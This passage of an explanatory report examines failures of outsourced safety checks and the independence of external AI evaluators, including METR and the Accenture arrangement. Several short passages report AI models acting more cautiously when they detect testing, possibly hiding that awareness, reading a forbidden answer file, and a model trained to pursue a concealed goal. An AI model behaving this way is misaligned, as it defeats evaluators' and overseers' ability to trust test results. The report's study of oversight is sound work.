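French courts reached conflicting decisions on TÜV's liability. A court first ordered TÜV to pay about $6.5 million to some 1,700 women, an appeal court overturned the award in 2015, and France's highest court sent the case back for retrial in 2018, AP reported at the time. The retrial court found TÜV negligent, according to AP's *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021). TÜV replied that PIP was really to blame. In a separate case, an appeal court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). France's highest court issued four more decisions in May 2023. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court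 in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) explains that both sides had appealed after several appeal courts reached "very different decisions" in 2021.

Lawmakers agreed on a remedy more quickly. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products.

### The dam at Brumadinho

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in south-eastern Brazil and killed 270 people. The dam belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers. Many of the dead were Vale's workers and contractors, some of them in the company canteen below the dam.

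Brazilian rules required Vale to file regular declarations, signed by an engineer, that the dam was stable. Vale hired the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German firm separate from TÜV Rheinland. The subsidiary's engineers signed declarations in June and September 2018.

Unlike PIP's certifier, these engineers had examined the right thing. They had calculated the dam's factor of safety, which is the strength of the material divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1.0 is on the point of failing. The engineers were most concerned that the wet mining waste would suddenly behave like a liquid, and for that danger they calculated a factor of 1.09. Specialists had recommended a minimum of 1.3, which would allow the waste to be 23% weaker than estimated before the dam failed. At 1.09 the margin is only about 8%, and estimates of the strength of mining waste can easily be wrong by that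 much. The engineers justified a lower minimum of 1.05 and signed.

Emails that investigators obtained after the collapse help explain why. In May 2018 one of the engineers told colleagues that, strictly speaking, the firm could not sign, but he expected Vale to press them to do so anyway. He later told police that when a Vale manager asked whether TÜV SÜD would sign or not, he understood that the contract was at risk. Prosecutors also alleged that Vale had replaced another auditing firm that declined to declare the dam stable.

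An expert panel appointed by Vale's lawyers concluded in December 2019 that the waste had liquefied and that the dam had shown no apparent signs of distress beforehand. The calculation was therefore the best warning available, but the declaration presented it as evidence that the dam was safe.

State prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide in January 2020, 11 from Vale and 5 from TÜV SÜD. In 2021, Vale agreed to pay 37.7 billion reais (about $7 billion at the time) in a settlement with the state of Minas Gerais and other public authorities. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of misleading investors with fraudulent stability declarations, and Vale paid $55.9 million to settle the case in 2023. TÜV SÜD denies that it is legally responsible for the collapse.

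### The Ali Enterprises factory

On September 11, 2012, more than 250 people died in a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi. Bars covered the windows, and most of the exits were locked. About three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions that includes fire safety.

Factories seek SA8000 certificates to satisfy foreign retailers, and they choose and pay the certifier. RINA, an Italian company, issued this factory's certificate, but a local firm inspected the factory on its behalf. Two inspectors visited and reported that it met the standard. Surviving workers told journalists that managers had known about inspections in advance and coached staff on what to say. KiK, the German discount retailer that bought most of the factory's output, had also relied on earlier private audits.

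An inspector does not need special expertise to see that a door is locked. The inspectors may have come on a day when the exits were open, not tried the doors, or recorded what managers told them. No public account shows which of these happened. In any case, anyone abroad who wanted to know whether the exits worked had to trust an Italian company, which was trusting a Pakistani one.

The courts and inquiries mostly dealt with other people. A judicial inquiry in 2012 blamed the factory's owners and government departments, and attributed the fire to an electrical fault. Later investigators concluded that it was arson connected with extortion, and in 2020 a Karachi court sentenced two men to death for it. Arson doesn't explain why so many people failed to get out. Forensic Architecture, a research group at the University of London, made a computer reconstruction of the fire for a case against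 KiK and concluded that working exits and alarms would have saved many lives. The group was producing evidence for the claimants, but its conclusion is hard to dispute because exits were locked.

A German court dismissed that case in 2019 because the claimants had sued too late. KiK had already agreed to pay about $5 million in compensation. Campaigners filed a complaint against RINA with an Italian government office that mediates disputes about corporate conduct, but the mediation ended without a settlement.

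### The allegations against Delve

The most recent case, and the closest to AI, involves Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023 that sells software to help companies prepare for SOC 2 audits. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on whether a company has the security controls it describes. Business customers often demand one before buying software, and the lender in the earlier example would probably ask its monitoring vendor for one. Delve's customers pay Delve, and can bring their own auditor or use one from its network.

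In December 2025 someone anonymously emailed a few hundred of those customers to say that their audit reports were fraudulent and had leaked through a public spreadsheet. Some of the recipients compared notes and published their findings the following March under the name DeepDelver. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, summarises their central claim that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, with only the client's name and logo changed. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, also alleges that Delve's software supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that more than 99% of its recent clients went through the same two audit firms. If Delve also wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, as DeepDelver alleges, the auditors looked at very little.

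In the group's account of its own purchase, Delve first asked $15,000 for a SOC 2 report. After the customer mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and included a second certification and a 200-hour security test. The customer then adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. By this account, the customer was a victim of the arrangement but also took part in it, since its own customers would read those policies.

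Delve denies the allegations. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company does not issue reports, that licensed auditors test the controls independently, and that similar wording is to be expected when clients follow the same standard. It also says that Delve's templates for policies and minutes are only starting points. The argument about wording is reasonable, since any two audits against one standard will describe many of the same controls, but it would not explain identical test results or identical descriptions of different businesses. Delve itself says that customers edit a draft report before the auditors test anything. The two sides dispute whether those drafts already contained the auditors' conclusions.

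Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, was more conciliatory in a second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He apologised for falling short of the company's standards, offered customers free repeat audits, and said Delve was removing some firms from its auditor network and halting any automation that touched audits. He also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen data and used it in a smear campaign. Offering these remedies is not an admission of fraud. But he described the leaked document as Delve's own audit-tracking spreadsheet, which makes it hard to dismiss the leak as a forgery, even if DeepDelver misread it or used it selectively.

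No regulator had opened a formal case by April 4, according to Analytics Drift. Customers acted sooner, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names three that announced they were switching to rival platforms.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC 2 audits, has acted on the general problem without naming Delve. Accountants were concerned before the allegations. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, published that February, an auditor described reports so alike that only the client's logo differed. His firm competes with cheap auditors, but the AICPA evidently took the concern seriously. Accounting firms review one another's work under its supervision, and in May it told reviewers that checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC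 2 risks* explains that if a reviewer sees warning signs, such as implausibly fast audits, the review team may need to compare about five audits from different partners. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests would suggest that the firm had broken professional standards. The change is sensible because a copied report can look good until someone compares it with another. The AICPA has also proposed new criteria for SOC 2 audits and is taking comments until mid-January, according to Journal of Accountancy, but better criteria will help only if auditors apply them.

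A lawsuit has since connected Delve to the AI industry. In late March 2026, hackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used piece of open-source software that connects applications to language models. The code was available for only about 40 minutes, but it affected companies including Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers. In April, contractors whose data Mercor held sued Mercor, LiteLLM's maker and Delve in federal court in Texas. According to ComplianceHub, they claim that LiteLLM had displayed security certifications that were obtained through Delve and based on fabricated evidence. The defendants have not been found liable. Even if the certifications were worthless, the contractors would have difficulty proving that this caused the breach, because a thorough audit might not have stopped hackers from stealing the credentials used to publish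 the software. Mercor was also not a customer of Delve, so the contractors were connected to Delve only through Mercor and LiteLLM's maker.

### How the checks went wrong

The cases look alike from a distance, but the evidence for each cause varies a great deal.

| | PIP | Brumadinho | Ali Enterprises | Delve (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork examined instead of the thing itself | Yes | No | Possibly | Yes |
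| Announced visits | Yes | No known role | According to workers | Not relevant |
| Pressure to keep the client | Possible, but unproven | Shown in emails and testimony | Possible, but unproven | Possible, but unproven |
| Who relied on the result | Surgeons and patients | Mining regulator | Foreign retailers | Clients' customers |

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. Unannounced visits and product tests would probably have exposed PIP, but they would not have helped at Brumadinho, where the engineers already knew the critical safety figure and needed to be able to refuse certification without losing work. A lender therefore has to ask what its testing firm examined and also what would happen to the firm if it reported bad news, a question that can be overlooked when the firm describes its tests in detail.

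PIP showed TÜV records of one gel while patients received another. An AI vendor could similarly submit one version of a model for testing and supply customers with a different one, either deliberately or because it has since updated the model. The lender can guard against this by saving the tested version's answers to a fixed set of applications and comparing them with the answers from the version in use. Announced visits also have a parallel, since some language models answer more cautiously when the user appears to work at an AI lab. Even if an evaluator hides the date of a test from the developer's staff, the model may still detect that it is being tested.

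Commercial pressure is harder to demonstrate because people rarely write it down. The TÜV SÜD emails are an exception. In the other cases, the checker had a reason to please the client, as credit rating agencies do when the companies they rate pay their fees, but that doesn't prove the checker acted on it. Negligence or a low price could also explain a careless inspection. Even an honest auditor who is paid $6,000 for two certifications and a long security test can't spend much time on any of them.

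The last row of the table concerns people who might have looked more closely without a certificate to rely on. Chio, who runs a company that sells vendor-risk software and so benefits from doubts about SOC 2, argues that customers take a report as a sign that they need not investigate further. An invented example shows how relying on a decent check can make a serious fault less likely to be found. If 20 customers each examine a vendor and each has a 10% chance of finding the fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 88%, provided their checks are independent. If 18 of them stop looking because a certifier now checks the vendor, and the certifier has a 60% chance of finding the fault, the chance that somebody finds it falls to 68%, even though the certifier is six times as likely to find it as any single customer.

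Whether a certifier improves detection depends on how many customers would otherwise have checked for themselves. If only five would have, their combined chance of finding the problem was 41%, and the certifier is an improvement even if all five stop checking. Surgeons had no practical way to test silicone, so PIP's certificate probably replaced few checks by them. Software buyers can question a vendor about its security, and a lender can test a credit model on invented applicants, so they have more to lose by relying on a certificate alone. The Basel Committee advises banks to use several forms of assurance for a critical service so that they don't depend on just one.

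### Why four failures don't give a failure rate

These cases cannot show that outsourced checks are unreliable, because people remember them for having failed. They leave out the many medical devices that notified bodies certified and that work as they should, and the dams that outside engineers correctly declared stable. They also leave out bad checks that did no visible harm. The true failure rate could therefore be much lower or much higher than these cases suggest.

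Outsourced checks are also hard to compare with in-house ones because their failures are more likely to become public. An outside check leaves behind a certificate, a contract and a second company to sue, while an in-house failure may leave only an internal memo. In a hypothetical 10,000 checks of each kind, outsiders might fail 100 times and in-house teams 200 times. If half of the outsourced failures but only a tenth of the in-house ones became public, people would hear of 50 outsourced failures and 20 in-house ones. Outsourced checks would then seem to fail more than twice as often as in-house checks, although their actual failure rate was half as high.

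In-house checks also failed in these cases. PIP's employees helped deceive the certifier. Vale had its own dam specialists. The managers of Ali Enterprises walked past the locked exits every day, and at least one Delve customer signed policies it knew were wrong. Government inspection didn't do much better in Brazil or Pakistan. Moving the checks in-house would have given them to people with at least as much reason to ignore problems.

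The same bias affects how the four problems came to light. Doctors, a collapse, a fire and a leak exposed them before any certifier or overseer did. This doesn't show that oversight of certifiers doesn't work, because if an overseer had caught PIP's certifier in its second year, before many women had received the implants, there would have been no scandal to study.

The cases are still good evidence for some narrower claims. One case is enough to show that a product can be deadly despite a legal requirement, a reputable certifier and a valid certificate. The cases also show how a check can fail, since emails and hidden drums are direct evidence of what people did. Comparisons within a single case are stronger evidence than a count of scandals. If the prosecutors are right that one firm declined to declare Vale's dam stable and its replacement agreed to do so, the choice of auditor mattered,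 because the dam was the same.

AI oversight may produce fewer such cases even if it fails more often, because the people affected may not notice. A patient whose implant bursts will go back to her surgeon, but an applicant refused by a faulty credit model will usually assume the refusal was correct. AI evaluation has had incidents in 2026, but far too few to estimate how often they happen. Testing whether the way a checker is chosen and paid changes what it reports requires an experiment that varies only that arrangement, like the one researchers ran with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

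## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. At first the factories chose and paid the auditors, much as PIP did with its certifier. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). With the regulator's help, they ran a two-year trial on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 factories to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

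The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings came close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. An implausible number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules during the same period were also more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on replacing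 dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old rules, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. This is a modest change, which would move a factory from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile if emissions followed a bell curve. But any drop matters, because more accurate reports don't reduce pollution by themselves. The factories presumably expected the regulator to act on them.

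The trial cannot show how much of this came from changing who paid, because no group had central payment alone. Every factory under the new rules also had an assigned auditor and the possibility of a repeat check. Pay for accuracy started a year after the other changes, but its effect is also hard to separate, because by then the auditors had had a year to learn that the repeat checks were real.

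The parts probably depend on one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator makes a profit of $50,000 a year from a client, hopes to keep that client for five more years, and thinks a damaging report would raise the chance of losing it by 60 percentage points. An honest report then costs the evaluator 0.6 × 5 × $50,000, or $150,000. If repeat checks catch one false report in five, the penalty for a false report would have to exceed $750,000 to make honesty more profitable. Random assignment removes the $150,000 cost, because the client no longer decides which evaluator comes back, and a small penalty is then enough. If the client still picks the evaluator, central payment leaves that cost in place and could achieve very little.

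### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, investors paid for these grades. Moody's then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. For a few years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P, its main rival, and both agencies often rated the same bonds.

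*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings before and after S&P began charging issuers in 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was largest where S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer. The study was not a randomised trial, and S&P may have changed in other ways in 1974. It comes closer than the Gujarat trial to isolating the effect of who pays, although issuers also gained the power to choose the rating agency when they became responsible for paying it.

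The same arrangement later covered securities built from thousands of home loans. These were more profitable to rate than ordinary bonds, and a few investment banks brought most of the business. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the ones it liked. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), Moody's revenue from such products grew from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, or 44% of the company's total. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them.

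Payment cannot explain all of those downgrades. The agencies' models also assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once, a mistake that many investors made with their own money. Still, the later settlements contain some direct evidence of commercial pressure. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to the US Justice Department and a group of states, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay almost $864 million. Neither admitted breaking the law, but S&P acknowledged in its settlement that concern for its relationships with issuers had influenced when it updated its rating models.

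The prospect of the next contract was enough to get a good rating from S&P, without any extra payment. So a ban on fees that depend on the result, such as OpenAI's policy for its assessors, removes only the crudest incentive to give a favorable assessment.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on September 18, 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to test models, observe them during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, question employees directly and report incidents.

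If they spread the planned investment of at least $1 billion each evenly over the five years, together they would spend at least $400 million a year, far more than any nonprofit evaluator's budget. But that is what they expect to invest in building capacity, and we can't tell from it how much Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate Claude. Accenture is putting its own money into a new line of business, with Anthropic as an important early customer.

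Accenture also already had a large stake in Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced the previous December that the two companies were forming a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, its consultants would have to explain the fault to clients who had bought Claude on their advice.

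Accounting has had this problem too. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but no comparable law covers AI evaluators.

Accenture's size may not be enough to protect its independence. The firm takes in roughly $70 billion a year and could survive losing Anthropic, whereas a small testing company might not survive losing its main client. But Andersen was also large, and Enron supplied well under 1% of its worldwide revenue. Enron still mattered hugely to the Houston partners who signed its audits. The question for Accenture is therefore who sets the pay and promotion of the people it places inside Anthropic. Faculty, the Accenture business that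 leads the work, could be well protected if its managers do not answer to anyone with a sales target for Claude.

On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Under its conditions, an embedded evaluator should, among other things, have no other significant commercial business with the company, accept no reward that depends on its findings, and have funding that is secure even if its conclusions are unflattering. Accenture clearly does not meet the condition about other business. The signatories include staff of METR and Transluce, which do similar work and have an interest in rules that exclude a large consulting firm, but the condition is close to the rules accountants have worked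 under since Enron.

Anthropic pays for the embedded evaluators' work directly, though it says it would prefer pooled or government money. No settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and waiting for one could have meant having no embedded evaluators for some time. But the preference also means that Anthropic agrees with its critics about the weakness of paying evaluators directly.

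### METR and the other kinds of dependence

METR avoids the most obvious problem by accepting no compensation for its risk assessments or model evaluations. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units by which developers charge for using a model. It uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering.

A developer can have influence over an evaluation even when it doesn't pay the evaluator. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement before the model's release that September. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR stated all this at the top of the page.

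In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) makes the fullest case against relying on METR and answers the title's question with a flat no. The essay responds to Amodei, who had named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator and compared such evaluators to bank supervisors.

Gyges's main objection is social. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to an audit client would have to withdraw, and that METR's staff, unlike bank supervisors, would be examining their own friends or their managers' friends.

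An evaluator can also have indirect financial ties to AI companies. Gyges points out that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, so a gift of tokens worth millions of dollars is a form of support. Gyges also traces METR's donations to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is the largest funder of nonprofit work on AI and is itself funded mainly by investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR grew out of an organisation that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut that tie, but notes that it recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had financed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that this cannot be proved.

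Finally, METR's staff know that Anthropic can withdraw their access if they make themselves unwelcome. This may be the most important of the objections, although Gyges treats it as the least important. The threat of losing access can influence an evaluator in the same way as the threat of losing a fee. In the invented calculation above, METR has no $50,000 annual profit to lose, but it has access that its researchers value highly and cannot buy elsewhere. A developer who decides each year whether to renew that access has the same power over the evaluator as a factory owner in Gujarat had over an auditor.

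The best reply comes from METR's own reports. Two months after Gyges wrote, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A captive evaluator would probably have kept quiet about both. Still, Anthropic could tolerate these disagreements. Nobody has yet seen how it would respond if METR concluded that it must withdraw its main product.

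METR's defenders can also say that Anthropic, not METR, made the comparison with bank supervisors. In an earlier statement, reposted as *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. The statement predates the embedding arrangement, so it does not settle what METR's role is now, but it makes it hard to accuse METR of having long oversold itself.

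Social ties are partly a consequence of having expertise in so small a field. An evaluator with no friends in the field might be more independent but understand much less. Friends inside a company can also mention problems that never reach an official document. That is a reason to recuse people with close ties from particular assessments rather than ignore the ties.

Expelling METR would also hurt Anthropic. The company announced METR's access publicly, so ending it after a critical report would attract the attention Anthropic wanted to avoid. A developer could show displeasure with less harm to itself by taking longer to answer questions, offering a narrower set of documents next time, or quietly giving more work to another evaluator.

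Experience in banking suggests that Gyges is right about the social problem but overstates how well its solution would work. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to review its supervision of large banks before the financial crisis. He found that examiners had been too deferential to the banks. Some had grown reluctant to challenge a bank after spending every day inside it, even though they had the legal power to do so. Evaluators embedded in an AI company would probably become deferential too, however they were paid. Rotating staff and having people who work off site review the conclusions would help.

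### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Four kinds of remedy come up repeatedly in proposals for AI evaluation. The Gujarat reform included only two of them, but it also added repeat checks, which few proposals mention.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves in place | In the Gujarat trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on holding equity | A direct stake in the company's value | Fees, job prospects, friendships and access | No |
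| Disclosure of conflicts | Readers' ignorance of the conflict | The conflict | No |
| Pooled or public funding | The company's control of the fee | Its choice of evaluator, unless that changes too | Yes, in the package |
| Assignment by a third party | The company's choice of evaluator | Its control over access | Yes, in the package |
| Repeat checks | The evaluator's confidence that nobody will notice | Disputes over what the right answer was | Yes, in the package |

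**Equity bans** are the simplest. American securities rules already forbid accountants on an audit, and their immediate families, from owning shares in the company being audited. There is little reason to hold AI evaluators to a looser rule, and a ban costs almost nothing to enforce. But it would not have helped in the cases discussed so far. The engineers at Brumadinho and the auditors in Gujarat wanted to be hired again, and nobody has shown that either group owned shares in its clients.

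Banning an evaluator's staff from owning shares in the developer also leaves out the evaluator's donors. If a foundation pays for the evaluator and the foundation's backers own part of the developer, the evaluator's budget still depends on the developer's shareholders. Extending the ban to donors would close that gap, but it would remove much of the money now available to nonprofit evaluators, because some of the wealthiest people who care about AI safety invested early in AI companies.

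**Disclosure** has gone furthest in practice. On December 4, 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist, which sets minimum conditions for evaluations described as independent. The AI system's supplier must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so evaluators wrote their own rules, as most professions did at first.

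Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in the standard. The checklist question covers only staff who "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, finished a consulting contract last week or has a job offer in hand can truthfully answer no. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about earlier years as well; *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

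Because of this gap, the checklist entry for simultaneous employment read "No" in METR's October assessment of Anthropic, even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR told readers more than the checklist required. In another of Bak-Coleman's examples, a researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention his recent employment.

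AEF-1 also has weak rules on competitors. It requires an evaluator to disclose a stake held by a competitor of the company being evaluated, but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a reader of a harsh Goodfire report on OpenAI would want to know about the investment. American heart associations that write treatment guidelines are stricter. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

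Bak-Coleman calls these evaluations "captured", but the examples show only that conflicts can pass through the checklist, not that a conflict changed a finding. Most of the gaps would be easy to fix. AEF-1 could cover the past four years, pending job offers and close relatives beyond a spouse or dependant, and require people with conflicts to step aside as well as disclose them.

Even perfect disclosure might do less than its supporters hope. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people guessing discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were worse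 than without disclosure. Professional evaluators have reputations to protect and may behave differently from students guessing at coins, but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosing a conflict of interest solves it.

**Pooled funding** would cut the direct financial link between a developer and its evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposed that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first money, and because it already exists, the fund would be quick to set up. No single company could then punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. But the Forum belongs to the developers, who as a group would still have reason to prefer evaluators who do not ask for too much.

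A compulsory levy would prevent developers from withdrawing funding from an evaluator because they disliked its inspections. American public companies have had to pay such a levy since 2002. The fees, which depend on company size, support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the companies' auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for standard terms that stop developers shopping for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between developers and audit firms.

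The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single new body to handle both accreditation and funding. According to its summary, AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. That is too strong, since METR has evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involved. The claim is much closer to the truth for unreleased models, which nobody can test without the developer's permission.

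**Assignment by a third party** is the option best supported by the Gujarat trial, but it has the least support from industry. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015 based on the trial. After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted in 2010 for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would assign a rating agency to each new mortgage-type security. The final law told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first. The commission reported in 2012 but did not set up the board, so issuers still choose and pay their raters.

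Random assignment, however, works best when auditors are interchangeable, and testing whether a model would deceive its users is a less standard skill than measuring soot. AI has perhaps a few dozen capable evaluation groups, with different specialities, so a lottery among all of them would sometimes assign a biosecurity team to test a model's hacking skills. An evaluator with a guaranteed share of the work also has less reason to improve. Drawing lots among accredited groups within each speciality would mostly solve the first problem, and paying for accuracy would partly solve the second.

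Checking accuracy is the harder part of the Gujarat approach to apply to AI. A second technician there could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the readings. Some AI tests can be checked similarly, by having another team rerun the same tasks on a saved copy of the same model and compare the scores. But a judgement that a model is unlikely to pursue hidden goals can't be checked by repeating a measurement.

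One solution is to test evaluators on models with known faults. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. An accrediting body could run such exercises regularly and give more work to the groups that do well. Evaluators who find planted faults may still miss faults that arose by accident, but the exercises would provide the first measure of evaluators' accuracy that did not rely on their clients' opinions.

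The Gujarat evidence supports a package in which someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator, the money comes from a pool, and someone else repeats part of the evaluation. It lends no particular support to disclosure rules or equity bans, which are worth having for other reasons, and it does not show that pooled money would help if developers still chose the evaluator. The trial also did not test METR's situation, in which the evaluator receives no fee but the developer still controls access.

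The trial also depended on the law, which required Gujarat's factories to be audited and let the regulator that read the reports punish the factories. A frontier developer in the United States can currently refuse an evaluator sent by a clearinghouse, so assignment would need either legislation or a promise that the developer would find hard to break.

Lenders could start without either. Suppose 50 lenders use the same credit model and each would have bought its own test report. They could instead pay into a fund run by their trade association. The association would pick a testing firm at random from a list of qualified firms and have another firm repeat a tenth of the tests. The model's developer might dislike this, but the lenders are its customers and could require its cooperation in their contracts.

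## How much can outside evaluators of frontier AI see and publish?

Even if developers no longer chose and paid their evaluators, they would still control what the evaluators see. In 2025 and 2026 the leading American developers gave outside evaluators much more access to their unreleased models, training records and staff, but usually kept some control over what the evaluators could publish.

### What each level of access can show

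The most basic access is the app or paid API that any customer uses. If an evaluator can get a model to do something dangerous there, so can the public. The evaluator can't conclude much from a refusal, because a safety filter may be hiding an ability the model has. An evaluator with only this access also learns nothing about models that the company uses only internally.

Developers can remove that obstacle by supplying a version without the safety filters. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version from OpenAI. Failure at a dangerous task is better evidence that a model lacks the ability when the model is unfiltered, although the testers may not have found the right instructions or tools. Comparing the two versions also shows how much difference the safeguards make.

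A model's raw chain of thought is the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Customers often see only a summary. An evaluator with the full text can discover that a model found the right answer in a file it was not supposed to open. It is harder to draw conclusions from reasoning that looks innocent. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than the previous model that it was being tested. The new model may have noticed the tests less often, or it may have noticed them without saying so.

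Internal documents, such as incident records, reports from monitoring systems and the company's own risk analysis, let an evaluator assess the company as well as the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many dangers depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and that some of the worst could arise inside the company long before release. Records can also help evaluators find rare faults. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. An evaluator that runs 300 tasks has about a 3% chance of seeing it, while one that can search the records of 50,000 tasks should find about five cases, if it can recognise them.

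Staff interviews help an evaluator interpret the documents. An engineer can explain why a figure looks odd or admit that nobody follows a written procedure. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, METR used internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. But employees can be mistaken or guarded, so an evaluator needs other evidence for any important claim they make.

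Evaluators with employee-like access can look for things that nobody thought to show them. They work on company equipment, use its internal tools and can follow up a surprising document by finding the person who wrote it. Evaluators with less access have little chance of finding out what the company left out of its own account. Even employee-like access can't prove that nothing is missing, because the company sets the permissions.

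### Generating facts and analysing evidence

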